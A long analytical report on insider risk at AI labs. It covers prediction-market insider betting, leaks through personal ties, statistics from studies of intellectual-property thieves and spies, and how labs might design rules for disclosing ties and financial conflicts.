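Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that shows which account (or "wallet") made each bet but not who owns it. Unusual Whales, a company that sells financial data, searched this ledger for suspicious bets on events at OpenAI since March 2023, based on factors such as each account's age, trading history and stake. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, according to a Wired summary quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The bets were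 on the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and on whether Altman would keep his job.

In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome, or about $23,800 each on average. Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, describes a smaller group of accounts that bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by December 13 that year. The company released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000.

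The browser bets are hard to explain as luck, but the analysis has several weaknesses. The sixty wallets may belong to fewer than sixty people, since one person can open many and someone hiding a large bet has good reason to. The trades also do not show where the information came from. A contractor, a business partner, a journalist with advance notice or an employee's housemate could have known the browser's launch date, or an outsider might have pieced it together from rumors.

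Some of the flagged bets look like weaker evidence of inside information given the news at the time. Two days after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet on his return, made over $16,000 and never traded with it again. By that weekend, though, employees were threatening to resign and Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, so an outsider who followed the news could have made the same bet.

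The data also has a statistical problem, because new accounts that bet heavily attract attention when they win but not when they lose. A fair test would count both wins and losses. If new wallets lost as often as other bettors on dates when OpenAI released nothing, the winning clusters would be much weaker evidence of insider trading. Neither Gizmodo nor Slashdot reports such a comparison. Unusual Whales' chief executive, Matt Saincome, concluded from the data that "this is happening all over the place," but 77 suspected positions are not enough to prove that. OpenAI has not linked the dismissed employee to any of those positions.

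It is not known whether a rival has ever acted on one of these price movements. Forty hours' notice of a browser launch would have given a competitor time to do little more than prepare a press statement. Bets placed weeks before a major model release would be more useful, because the competitor could still move its own launch. A longer warning would also be likely in that case, since a contract far from its deadline tends to be cheap and offers an insider a larger return.

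OpenAI evidently had a rule against such bets and found at least one person who broke it, so the missing safeguard is harder to identify in this case. Perhaps too many people knew the launch dates. A ban on betting by employees also does not cover people outside the company who hear a date from an employee they live with.

### Later cases and new rules

The clearest later case of alleged betting on company secrets involves Google, but not a model launch. On May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against a Google software engineer based in Switzerland, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, filed a civil complaint the same day. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) describes the allegation that the engineer used confidential search data to bet on Google's "Year in Search" rankings and made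 about $1.2 million. Prosecutors say the engineer looked up the data with an internal company tool, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*.

The complaint also explains why inside information pays so well in these markets. According to Fortune (2026), the engineer allegedly bet that the singer d4vd would be the year's most-searched person when the market price implied a near-zero chance. A contract bought for 2 cents pays fifty times its cost if the bet wins. The charges remain allegations, and the defense filed a motion to dismiss them in early September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* calls the theory behind the charges novel.

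Prediction markets have meanwhile become stricter about insider trading. Tupikova reported in August 2026 that Polymarket had referred dozens of suspected insider traders to the Justice Department (*Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). Kalshi bans bets by people who work for the organization whose information settles a contract, and by anyone who can influence the result. Under these rules, it fined a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast about $20,000, suspended the editor's account for two years and referred the matter to the CFTC, according to *When Content Becomes Confidential*, a commentary by the law firm Seward & Kissel. Kalshi said it had opened more than 200 insider trading investigations in a year.

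Seward & Kissel suggest that employers ban staff from trading in contracts related to their work, require advance approval, or make staff disclose their trading accounts. A lab could adopt all three fairly cheaply. They would be less effective against an employee who opens a new Polymarket wallet or gives the date to a friend than against one who bets under their own name.

Outside prediction markets, the public cases mostly concern files, recordings and recruitment. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that a federal judge in California upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted the engineer of espionage. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence of intentional collusion with the Chinese government. xAI's trade secret suits and Apple's suit against OpenAI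 concern people who changed employers. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder that the engineer allegedly planted, which is very different from confiding in a partner.

### Friends and partners at different labs

Friendships and relationships between people at different labs usually become public through stories about something else. Open Philanthropy reported Karnofsky's shared house and his engagement to Daniela Amodei because it was explaining a grant. Anthropic, where she was president, later hired him, so both then worked at the same company. The relationship in the Zoph case, which had begun at OpenAI, became public because two companies were fighting over the same staff.

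That fight also shows how a group of friends or colleagues can span two labs. Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, like Zoph, had worked at OpenAI before helping to start Thinking Machines. They returned to OpenAI with him, and OpenAI arranged for both to report to him. Anyone who stayed at Thinking Machines now had several former colleagues at a competitor who knew the start-up's plans as of mid-January.

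Kahn and Goldman's article contains a small example of how information moves through such a group. A former OpenAI researcher who kept in touch with people at Thinking Machines told the two journalists that some staff there had been frustrated by the lack of a clear product direction, and that the problem had since eased. This is mild gossip, and the employees who shared it may not have thought of it as confidential. But an investor or competitor would have liked to know that a start-up worth $12 billion was unsure what to build. The information went from employees to a friend outside the company and then to the journalists without anyone needing to copy a file.

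Banning such conversations would be unwise and nearly impossible for a lab. But the episode suggests that employers should tell staff which subjects are most sensitive, because people who would never describe a training method may talk freely about morale or a change of plan.

### What three cases can support

All three episodes became public for reasons that had little to do with how much damage they did. A news outlet exposed Zilis's tie, and a billionaire's lawsuit supplied the messages. Zoph's dismissal became news because he was prominent and OpenAI wanted him. The bets were recorded on a public ledger. If a researcher tells a spouse at another lab about a failed experiment, the conversation leaves no such record. If the marriage also stays happy and the spouse's employer quietly drops a similar project, no lawsuit or news story exposes the leak, and neither lab may ever learn about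 it.

The public record therefore overrepresents cases involving famous people, quarrels and money, and it can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur. One known leak could mean two leaks in total if half of them come to light, or a hundred if only one in a hundred does. Nobody knows which figure is closer.

The cases support some narrower conclusions. Information can pass for years through a tie that the employer knows about, as the Zilis evidence from 2017 and 2018 shows, so disclosure alone does not protect a company. A company may also learn of a serious conflict only because a journalist calls, even when the conflict involves a board member. If OpenAI's account is right, at least one employee with access to a frontier lab's secrets was willing to exploit them for personal profit. That employee needed no tie to a competitor, which is a reason not to spend the whole security budget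 on looking for such ties.

Of the known cases, Zoph's adds the least evidence about leaks, and counting it as a leak would be mistaken and unfair to him. It is more useful for testing whether a lab's procedures would let managers distinguish between an office relationship, a job negotiation and a theft within two days, which is the time Murati had.

Labs have better evidence in their own files than the publicly known cases provide. Each has presumably closed some investigations without making them public, including ones that cleared the person involved. If several labs gave anonymized summaries to a neutral body, researchers could at least compare how suspicions arose and how many were justified, though the summaries would still miss leaks that nobody suspected.

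## Estimating how often a tie leads to a leak

Too few cases are known at AI labs to calculate how often a tie leads to a leak. Researchers have assembled two larger collections of cases, one of employees who stole from American companies and one of Americans who spied. Both include only people the authorities identified, so they show what leakers have in common but not how many people with the same ties never leak. A lab can still use them, with a few assumptions, to estimate a plausible range for the rate.

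### Employees who took company secrets

The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, a computer security research group, has collected cases of insider crime since 2002. Its paper *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) draws on court records and press reports to analyze 48 thefts of confidential information. All 48 took place in the United States and were prosecuted there.

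The cases fell into two patterns. In 27, an "Entitled Independent" acted mostly alone and took material to a new job or a side business. In the other 21, an "Ambitious Leader" recruited insiders to steal for a larger purpose, such as starting a competing company. One leader ran the public finance department of a securities firm and had employees collect documents for a competitor. The leader submitted the whole group's resignation letters over a weekend, and they all started at the competitor the following week.

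| | Entitled Independent (27 cases) | Ambitious Leader (21 cases) | All 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of job dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Stole from their own area of work | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| Had helped develop what they stole | 37% | 62% | 48% |
| Planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% | 29% |
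| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Used explicit deception | 22% | 43% | 31% |

A new job was much more common in these cases than visible resentment. At the time of the theft, 65% of the insiders had already accepted a position at another company or started a competing one. The Software Engineering Institute (2012), CERT's parent organization, later used the timing of such thefts to argue for closer monitoring of departing employees.

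Theft can begin well before an employee's last month, so monitoring that starts at resignation can come too late. The *Insider Threat Brochure* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, describes David Yen Lee, who accepted a job with a Chinese competitor on February 27, 2009 and resigned on March 16. Lee admitted to downloading trade secrets for several months before resigning and received a 15-month prison sentence.

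Moore and colleagues do not give a single figure for how many secrets reached a competitor, but they report that 35% of the insiders stole to gain an immediate advantage at a new job. Among the Ambitious Leader cases, about half involved plans to build a competing product or win over the victim's clients, 38% involved helping a competitor the insider was going to work for, and 10% involved selling the information to a competitor. Many of the people working alone had vaguer intentions, and 37% took material in case they ever needed it.

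The evidence that Entitled Independents felt entitled to what they took is weaker than their name suggests. Moore and colleagues partly cite the finding that 60% of them had either helped develop the stolen material or signed an agreement about who owned it, but signing such an agreement hardly shows that someone felt like the owner. The researchers also suggest that Entitled Independents are more likely than Ambitious Leaders to steal their own work, but their figures suggest the opposite.

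The study does not report how many of the 48 insiders had a partner or friend at the company that benefited. In a quarter of the cases, someone outside the victim organization had recruited the insider. In one of these, an employee looking for a new job met someone online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. The employee was reluctant at first, but she sent more and more confidential information as the friendship grew and the requests continued.

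CERT also counted only people who deliberately misused their access to networks, systems or data, so its figures would not include a researcher who described a training method to a friend over dinner.

### Americans who spied

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) studies how the US military decides whom to trust with secrets. The fourth report in the espionage series it began in 1992, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 Americans. Most had criminal convictions, but the database also includes some who defected, died before trial or avoided prosecution despite clear evidence against them.

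Herbig divided them into three groups by the year in which they began spying, and identified each person's main motive from published sources.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) | Any part of the motive, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 37 |
| Divided loyalty | 15 | 13 | 24 | 30 |
| Resentment, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
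| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Over the whole period, money was the main motive for 49% of the spies, divided loyalty for 25% and resentment for 13%. Ingratiation, or trying to win another person's favor, was the main motive for 9%. It is the category closest to a personal relationship, but it includes people who wanted to please the foreign officer they reported to as well as a lover or relative.

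Counting secondary motives makes relationships look more important. In the most recent group, 22 of the 67 people (33%) acted at least partly to ingratiate themselves with someone. Herbig reports 16% because she divides by the total number of motives, and many people had several. Family members recruited 8 of the 209 spies and friends recruited 22, or 14% in total.

These categories depend on judgment. Spies often describe their motives in a flattering way after their arrest, and in some cases there is no other evidence of motive. The recent group also includes a different mix of offenses, because prosecutors have increasingly pursued leaks to the press, illegal exports and other crimes besides traditional spying. That change may explain part of the apparent shift from money to divided loyalty.

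#### Secrets given to a partner or a friend

Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer, worked as a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii and held a top-level security clearance. In June 2011 Bishop, then 59, met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference, and they became lovers. When she asked for help with her research, he took classified documents home to review and emailed her answers that contained classified information. He also told her about nuclear war plans, missile defenses and a secret meeting between the United States and South Korea.

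The clearance required Bishop to report contacts with foreign nationals. Bishop reported the woman but gave a masculine version of her name, which hid the affair. Bishop pleaded guilty and in 2014 received an 87-month prison sentence. Newspapers called the relationship a "honey trap," but prosecutors never charged the woman or revealed her name. An employer would have had to deal with a leak whether she was a spy or a student who used Bishop as a source.

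Another case in Herbig's report involved several kinds of tie. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped for a well-paid consulting job after leaving the government. Kuo took Bergersen to restaurants and on trips to Las Vegas, paid for the gambling, and suggested that Bergersen could become a partner in a new defense firm. Bergersen gave Kuo information that he thought was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was sending it to China. Yu Xin Kang, Kuo's employee and lover, was one of his couriers and carried material to Beijing. All three pleaded guilty to crimes related to the scheme.

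Bergersen was in a similar position to a researcher negotiating with a start-up. A friend offered him a better job and asked him for information, and he was wrong about who would receive it.

### The critical path

Most people with a lover abroad or a job offer betray nobody. Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist who also worked on CERT's 2011 study, and Laura Sellers proposed an account of what separates the few who do. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015), they describe four elements that tend to build up roughly in order:

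1. Personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder that affects judgment, a history of breaking rules, or relationships with people who have opposing interests.
2. Stress at work, at home or over money.
3. Concerning behavior that colleagues or managers could notice, such as security violations or unreported travel.
4. A poor response from the organization, which may ignore the problem or make it worse.

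A hypothetical researcher has always ignored inconvenient rules and has a partner who works for a rival. After losing a promotion, the researcher starts opening files from other people's projects. The manager could let this continue by ignoring it, or could give the researcher a new reason to leak by humiliating them in front of the team. Shaw and Sellers describe a former chief information officer who hacked a company years after it fired him and blamed his actions on the rude and abrupt way its security staff had treated him.

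Under this model, a close relationship with someone at a competitor can count as a predisposition even if the employee has done nothing wrong. Shaw and Sellers write that only a small minority of people with such predispositions ever act against their employers, and only after further stress. They add that good management or other favorable circumstances can take someone off the path.

The evidence for the model comes mainly from retrospective studies of offenders. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 20 of 24 convicted spies had difficulties with alcohol. In another, 80% of the offenders had already come to their employers' attention for behavior such as lateness, arguments with coworkers or security violations. Without the same figures for comparable employees who did nothing wrong, we can't tell how well these signs distinguish offenders from employees who are merely difficult.

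PERSEREC examined part of the model in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), which drew on published research and interviews with nine experts. Baweja and colleagues found solid evidence that personal predispositions are related to insider attacks. But they judged it premature to screen all Defense Department applicants for those traits, partly because the research relied heavily on individual cases and assessments made after the event. In the preface, PERSEREC's director called the model descriptive rather than predictive.

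Other researchers doubt that a single path exists. *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* draws on interviews about 99 attacks in the United Kingdom and identifies several routes, including the "show off", the "addict" and the disgruntled employee. *The prince of insiders*, by Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues, proposes several connected pathways to intellectual property theft.

Shaw has kept revising the model. *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* (Shaw, 2024) adds stress from events such as mergers and the pandemic, and describes two scoring tools, one that takes about two hours per person and one that takes 20 minutes. The two tools produce closely matching scores, so an investigator with little time can use the shorter one, but this agreement doesn't show that either tool is good at predicting who will leak. Shaw presents the model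 as a practical guide that generates hypotheses for researchers to test. A lab can reasonably use it to decide what support a struggling employee needs, but not to estimate the probability that the employee will leak.

### From the share of leakers with ties to the risk from a tie

In Herbig's most recent group, 39 of the 67 spies (58%) had foreign business or professional relationships or acquaintances. An employer needs to know the share of people with foreign contacts who spy. That share is far smaller, because a great many Americans have foreign contacts and very few of them are spies, so having such contacts is not a strong warning sign.

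Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(leak | tie) = P(tie | leak) × P(leak) ÷ P(tie)

To calculate the chance that someone with a tie will leak, a lab needs the share of leakers who have the tie, the share of all staff who leak (the base rate) and the share of all staff who have the tie. Studies of offenders can supply only the first of these.

Suppose that several labs together employ 10,000 people with access to secrets. The following numbers are invented:

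- One person in 1,000 deliberately passes a secret to a competitor in a given year, which makes 10 leakers.
- One person in five has a partner, close relative or housemate at a competitor, which makes 2,000 people with a close tie.
- Six of the 10 leakers have such a tie.

The yearly risk for someone with a close tie is therefore 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%. Among the other 8,000 people, four leak, or 0.05%. People with a close tie are six times as likely to leak, but 1,994 of the 2,000 leak nothing that year.

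The tie might not cause all six leaks. If the 2,000 people had leaked at the same rate as everyone else, one of them would have leaked, so the tie would account for about five. That estimate assumes the two groups are otherwise alike. Senior researchers probably have more friends and former colleagues at competitors and know more secrets, so their access could explain some of the difference. Someone with a spouse at one lab might also leak for an unrelated reason, such as selling secrets to a different lab.

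The answer depends heavily on the base rate. The table keeps the other two assumptions the same.

| Assumed base rate per year | Leakers among all 10,000 | Leakers among the 2,000 with a close tie | Yearly risk with a close tie | Yearly risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 60 | 3% | 0.5% |

A lab with 400 closely tied employees would expect 12 deliberate leaks a year from them at the highest rate and about one every eight years at the lowest. Nobody has published a measured base rate for AI labs, so either end is hard to rule out. The risk also accumulates, so at 0.3% a year, a particular person has about a 1.5% chance of leaking within five years.

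How broadly a lab defines a tie matters as much. Suppose it counts every friend and former colleague, so that 60% of all staff have a tie. If 60% of leakers have one too, the risk for someone with a tie is the same as the base rate. If 90% of staff have a tie but only 60% of leakers do, people with ties are less likely than average to leak. So in an industry where nearly everyone has friends at a competitor, finding that most leakers did too would be weak evidence that these friendships raise the risk.

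#### Leakers who get caught

Even the share of leakers with ties is uncertain, because investigators see only the leakers they catch. If investigators look harder at people with known ties, they will find more leaks in that group.

Imagine 100 leakers, of whom 20 have a close tie. If 20% of all staff also have one, the tie makes no difference to the risk. Investigators suspect spouses and housemates, so they catch half of the leakers with ties (10 people) but only one in ten of the others (8 people). Ten of the 18 known leakers, or 56%, have a tie. Anyone who put that figure into Bayes' rule would wrongly conclude that a tie nearly triples someone's risk.

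The error can also go the other way. Conversations at home leave little trace, so investigators may miss leaks through partners more often than any other kind. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the same doubt applies to the data from CERT and PERSEREC.

### How far lab researchers resemble spies and thieves

CERT's findings about job changes probably apply best to AI labs, because AI researchers often move between competitors. Nearly half of the thieves in CERT's cases had helped develop what they took, and a researcher may find it just as natural to keep the code for a method they invented. But the cases date from 2011 or earlier, and all were serious enough to reach a court, so they provide little evidence about researchers who keep a few slides and never open them again.

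The espionage data is harder to apply. Almost everyone understands that giving military secrets to a foreign government is a grave crime, but telling a friend at another American lab about a failed experiment may seem like ordinary shop talk. Minor leaks between labs therefore need much less of a motive and are likely to be more common than espionage. Divided loyalty might still be a motive, for example for a researcher who believes that a competitor will develop AI more safely.

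Money also works differently because a rival lab can legally hire a researcher, while a foreign government that wants a weapons analyst's knowledge usually has to pay for secrets. Even among spies, payment was less common than the motives suggest, since 68% of Herbig's most recent group received nothing.

Labs can learn more from Bishop's false report about the graduate student. People who most need to report a relationship may have the strongest reasons to disguise it, so a lab's records of reported ties could leave out some of the riskiest ones.

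Accidental disclosure is the largest gap in both collections. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employee has 200 evening conversations a year with a partner at a rival lab, and that the chance of giving away something valuable is 1 in 5,000 each time. The chance of at least one slip over a year is about 4%, more than ten times the 0.3% risk of a deliberate leak in the earlier example. The partner might ignore or forget what they heard, so most slips would do no harm. But a lab that bases its estimate only on convicted thieves and spies will leave out this risk.

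### Using a lab's own records

A lab can improve on these guesses by comparing its confirmed leakers with a random sample of employees who had similar jobs and access. If 60% of the leakers had a close tie, but so did 50% of the sample, the tie would deserve much less attention than it would seem to from the leakers alone. With only a handful of confirmed leaks, though, the comparison could easily be misleading.

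Years without an incident also help estimate the leak rate. Suppose 400 employees with close ties work at a lab for three years, a total of 1,200 person-years, and the lab finds no deliberate leak among them. A statistical rule of thumb for this situation is to divide 3 by the number of observations. The result, 0.25% a year, is roughly the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence.

This limit applies only to leaks that the lab would have detected. If it detects one leak in ten, the limit rises to 2.5% a year, close to the highest rate in the table. For secrets passed on in conversation, a lab may detect almost none, and three years without a detected leak would then be very weak evidence that nothing leaked.

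## Deciding which ties staff must report

A lab cannot compare staff who have close ties with staff who don't, or adjust anyone's access, until it knows who has which ties. The simplest way to find out is to ask, using a disclosure rule that requires staff to report certain ties. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide whom it covers, which ties count, what triggers a report, how soon the report is due, who receives it and who else may read it.

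### How the US government asks

Applicants for a US security clearance fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the Questionnaire for National Security Positions. It runs to more than 100 pages and covers homes, jobs, relatives, partners, debts and drug use. Applicants must also list foreign nationals with whom they have had close or continuing contact in the past seven years and share a bond of affection, influence, common interests or obligation. Lying on the form is a federal crime.

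Clearance holders used to fill in the SF-86 again only when the government reinvestigated them, typically every five years for Top Secret access and every ten for Secret, so a partner who arrived in the first year could go unreported for years. The Security Executive Agent (2017), a role held by the Director of National Intelligence, addressed that gap with a directive known as SEAD 3. It covers broadly the same matters as the SF-86, but people must report them beforehand or as soon as possible afterward, according to *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, a page by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC.

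SEAD 3 requires people with more access to report more. Everyone it covers, including contractors and consultants, must report foreign travel and any continuing association with a foreign national that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact." They must also report contacts in which they exchange personal information with a foreign national. This applies whether they met in person or online. Casual public contact is exempt. After the first report, they need to update it only if the relationship changes significantly.

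Staff with Secret access must also report arrests, foreign passports and debts more than 120 days overdue. The list for Top Secret access adds foreign business interests, bank accounts and property, windfalls of $10,000 or more, foreign roommates who stay over 30 days, and cohabitants and marriage, whatever the partner's nationality. None of these lists includes a second job at an American company.

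Even the government's guidance is inconsistent about whether a roommate is a cohabitant. SEAD 3 defines a cohabitant as someone who shares a home and a bond of affection or obligation, and it excludes roommates who live together for convenience. Both SEAD 3 and a question-and-answer sheet from ODNI cover roommates who are foreign nationals, but the ODNI sheet tells staff to report them "as cohabitants."

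Agencies can add their own requirements. The Department of Defense's *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* expands the reporting rules on subjects including cryptocurrency, mental health treatment and contact with the media. *Self Reporting*, an archived list from the Pentagon's vetting agency, includes engagements and intimate relationships.

Continuous vetting is meant to catch some of what people don't report. Automated systems check criminal, financial, terrorism and public records while someone holds a clearance, and alert an investigator if something new appears. These checks are good at finding an arrest or a bankruptcy, but they won't show a new romantic relationship unless the couple marry or get into legal or financial trouble together.

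### What fails when "foreign" becomes "competitor"

The defense rules cover foreign influence. A lab could try replacing "foreign" with "competitor", though this works better for some items than for others.

| Defense rule | Version for a lab | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Report foreign nationals with whom you have a bond of affection | Report friends at competitors | Badly, because nearly everyone has several |
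| Report cohabitants and marriage | Report a partner who works for a competitor | Well, and the lab can ignore partners who work elsewhere |
| Report foreign roommates after 30 days | Report housemates who work for a competitor | Fairly well |
| Get approval for foreign travel | Get approval to socialize with a competitor's staff | Not at all |
| Report foreign business interests and property | Report shares, paid work or board seats at a competitor | Well, once the lab sets a threshold |

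Requiring staff to report friends at competing labs would overwhelm reviewers. If 1,000 employees each have eight such friends, they would file 8,000 reports. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. If 200 employees each report one partner, close relative or housemate at a competitor, the review would take 50 hours.

Staff shouldn't have to guess which companies count as competitors, so a lab can keep a list of them by name. Unlike citizenship, which rarely changes and can be proved with a passport, a company's status as a competitor can change the day it announces a product. The lab can tell all staff when it adds a company, and anyone who already has a tie to that company then has a reason to report it.

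A disclosure form could itself become a small covert channel that passes a rival's information to the lab collecting the form. Reports under SEAD 3 include a foreign contact's occupation. If a lab's form did the same, an employee might write that a partner has just joined a rival's new chip team, and the lab would learn something about the rival's roadmap. The form should cover which competitor the partner works for but not what the partner works on.

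A lab also has less legal freedom than the government, which can refuse or withdraw a clearance with very little interference from the courts. A lab that moves someone off a project because of a marriage has to justify the decision under ordinary employment law.

Continuous vetting is the government practice least suited to a private lab. A private employer lacks the government's access to records, and those records wouldn't show the most important change anyway, a partner taking a job at a rival. Searching employees' social media for signs of romance might find a few cases but would considerably damage trust. Reminding staff to report their ties every year, and again whenever they move to a more sensitive project, would probably work better.

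### How lawyers grade relationships

Lawyers have a problem closer to the labs' own, because the people on the other side of a case are often their spouses, friends or former colleagues. The American Bar Association's *Conflicts Arising Out of a Lawyer's Personal Relationship with Opposing Counsel* (2020), better known as Formal Opinion 494, sorts these relationships by closeness.

| Relationship with opposing lawyer | Examples | What the lawyer should do |
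|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Living together as a couple, engaged, or in an exclusive relationship | Tell the client, and ordinarily get written consent before continuing |
| Intimate but less settled | Dating without being exclusive | Consider the risk carefully; telling the client and getting consent is the prudent course |
| Close friend | Regular socializing, joint family vacations, shared confidences, a mentor and protégé | Tell the client, and ordinarily get consent |
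| Other friend | Former colleagues who meet for an occasional meal | Perhaps tell the client; consent is not ordinarily needed |
| Acquaintance | Members of the same gym, committee or professional association | Nothing, though mentioning it may reassure the client |

A client may be unable to waive a conflict if friendship would keep the lawyer from making a justified complaint against an opponent. Even after the client consents, the committee expects lawyers to take precautions at home, since a partner could see papers left in view or overhear a phone call.

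The descriptions are more useful than the labels because two people can honestly disagree about whether they are close friends, but they know whether they go on vacation together. A lab could use several of these signs. The one about mentors and protégés is particularly relevant because AI researchers often stay in touch with the person who trained them.

A lead lawyer is also more likely to have a disqualifying conflict than a junior who researches one narrow question. One lawyer's relationship doesn't normally disqualify the whole firm, although it might if that lawyer is a managing partner. By the same reasoning, an engineer's marriage should not restrict the engineer's entire team, but a chief executive's might affect far more than one project.

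The committee considers a lawyer who wants to keep an affair secret. The lawyer can't get the client's informed consent without revealing the affair, so the lawyer probably can't take or keep the case. A lab could similarly let staff decline a sensitive project without saying why. The lab would learn less about the tie, but it would also reveal less about the project to that person.

The committee cites People v. Jackson, in which a California court reversed a criminal conviction in 1985 because the defense lawyer had been dating the prosecutor and hadn't told the defendant.

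The legal model fits a lab imperfectly because a legal case has two sides and eventually ends, and lawyers usually know who their opponents are, while a lab competes with the same companies for years and the secrets at risk change with each project. Still, nobody could follow a ban on "relationships with competitors," so a rule based on how close a relationship is makes a much better starting point.

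### What AI organizations ask for

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place relationship reporting at ISL4, the fourth of RAND's five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. Staff who can see the most sensitive insights would have to tell the lab's insider-risk team about every relationship that could create a conflict or expose them to coercion. The proposal is one sentence long and doesn't define "relationship" or set a deadline.

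ISL4 seems late to introduce a reporting requirement. ISL3 is supposed to stop most insider threats, and it includes background screening for new hires and software that watches for unusual behavior. The other measures at ISL4 include radio shielding and limits on international travel, which are far more burdensome than a short form. A lab far from ISL4 could sensibly ask its few dozen best-informed people whether they have partners at rival labs.

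OpenAI gives a partial view of its rules. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) refers to a separate Conflict of Interest Policy. The revised *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in a January announcement (OpenAI, 2026), lists "self-dealing, undisclosed activities, or relationships" among the conflicts that staff can report. The comma makes it unclear whether every relationship counts or only an undisclosed one. That is harmless in a list of examples, but in a disclosure rule it would leave staff unsure what to disclose. In its *Supplier Code*, OpenAI also tells suppliers to identify, disclose and manage conflicts that might influence their dealings with it.

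At Open Philanthropy, staff who investigate grants list their relevant relationships and financial interests, and the legal team narrows these lists to the conflicts that require action. Other staff report possible conflicts to the legal team and may tell their manager first. They should report a conflict as soon as they can reasonably foresee it. Under the policy, "over-disclosure will never be held against a team member," but failing to disclose can count as a performance issue.

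A grantmaker has an easier task than a lab in one respect. It mainly worries that a relationship will bias a funding decision, so it can bring in another reviewer. A lab's concern is that staff will talk about work at home, which another reviewer can't prevent.

The 2017 OpenAI grant is an example of public disclosure. Open Philanthropy published a write-up of the grant after letting OpenAI's staff review it. Besides the shared house and Karnofsky's engagement, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, the two OpenAI researchers who lived with Karnofsky, were its technical advisers. Readers could therefore consider the professional, domestic and family ties when judging the $30 million recommendation.

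Open Philanthropy later removed most of its older public disclosures, keeping a few where people had already discussed the relationship publicly or where readers needed to know about it to understand the grant. Its decision-makers still consider relationships before approving a grant. A lab has less reason to publish staff relationships, because a list of engineers' partners would be of little use to the public and very helpful to a spy or a recruiter. A lab could still reasonably publish the relationships of its directors and top executives.

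*AI Security Priorities* contains a good example of a specific disclosure. Three of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that tests AI security. The disclosure statement identifies two of them as co-founders who own shares and explains that several of the paper's recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. Independent reviewers read the statement before they assessed the paper, so they knew where to look for bias. A report that read only "I have a conflict involving Irregular" would have given them much less information.

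### Shares, investors and directors

Financial ties are easier to define than friendships. Open Philanthropy keeps a list of companies whose shares its staff may not trade. Its policy on personal investments covers individual stocks and bets on prediction markets, but not index funds or mutual funds. A lab could also exempt these funds, since owning an index fund gives staff little reason to help any one company in it.

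Many researchers arrive with shares in a former employer, which they may be unable to sell if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange. Instead of requiring them to sell, a lab can ask for the company's name and the shares' rough value, such as under $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, or more. It should also ask about a spouse's shares, because in California, stock that either spouse earns during a marriage normally belongs to both.

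A separate US securities rule generally requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director, top executive, large shareholder or one of their close relatives has a material interest. Recent filings by SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, show how large these transactions can be. xAI bought $506 million in goods and services from Tesla in 2025, according to Electrek (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX also owed about $9 billion to the investment firm of one of its directors.

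These filings focus on transactions, so they can omit competitive conflicts. Meyer notes that US companies don't have to mention in their annual proxy statements that a director has a stake in a competitor. Meta's 2023 statement described Andreessen's interests in two companies because those companies did business with Meta. So a lab has to ask its directors about their stakes in rivals, including stakes held through a fund.

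A lab must also ask its chief executive to report outside ties. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's directors were uneasy in 2023 about how little they knew of Altman's investments in start-ups. Some of those who voted to remove him reportedly felt they couldn't assess possible conflicts without proper disclosures. The report doesn't establish that any investment influenced a decision, but a board needs disclosures to judge whether one did.

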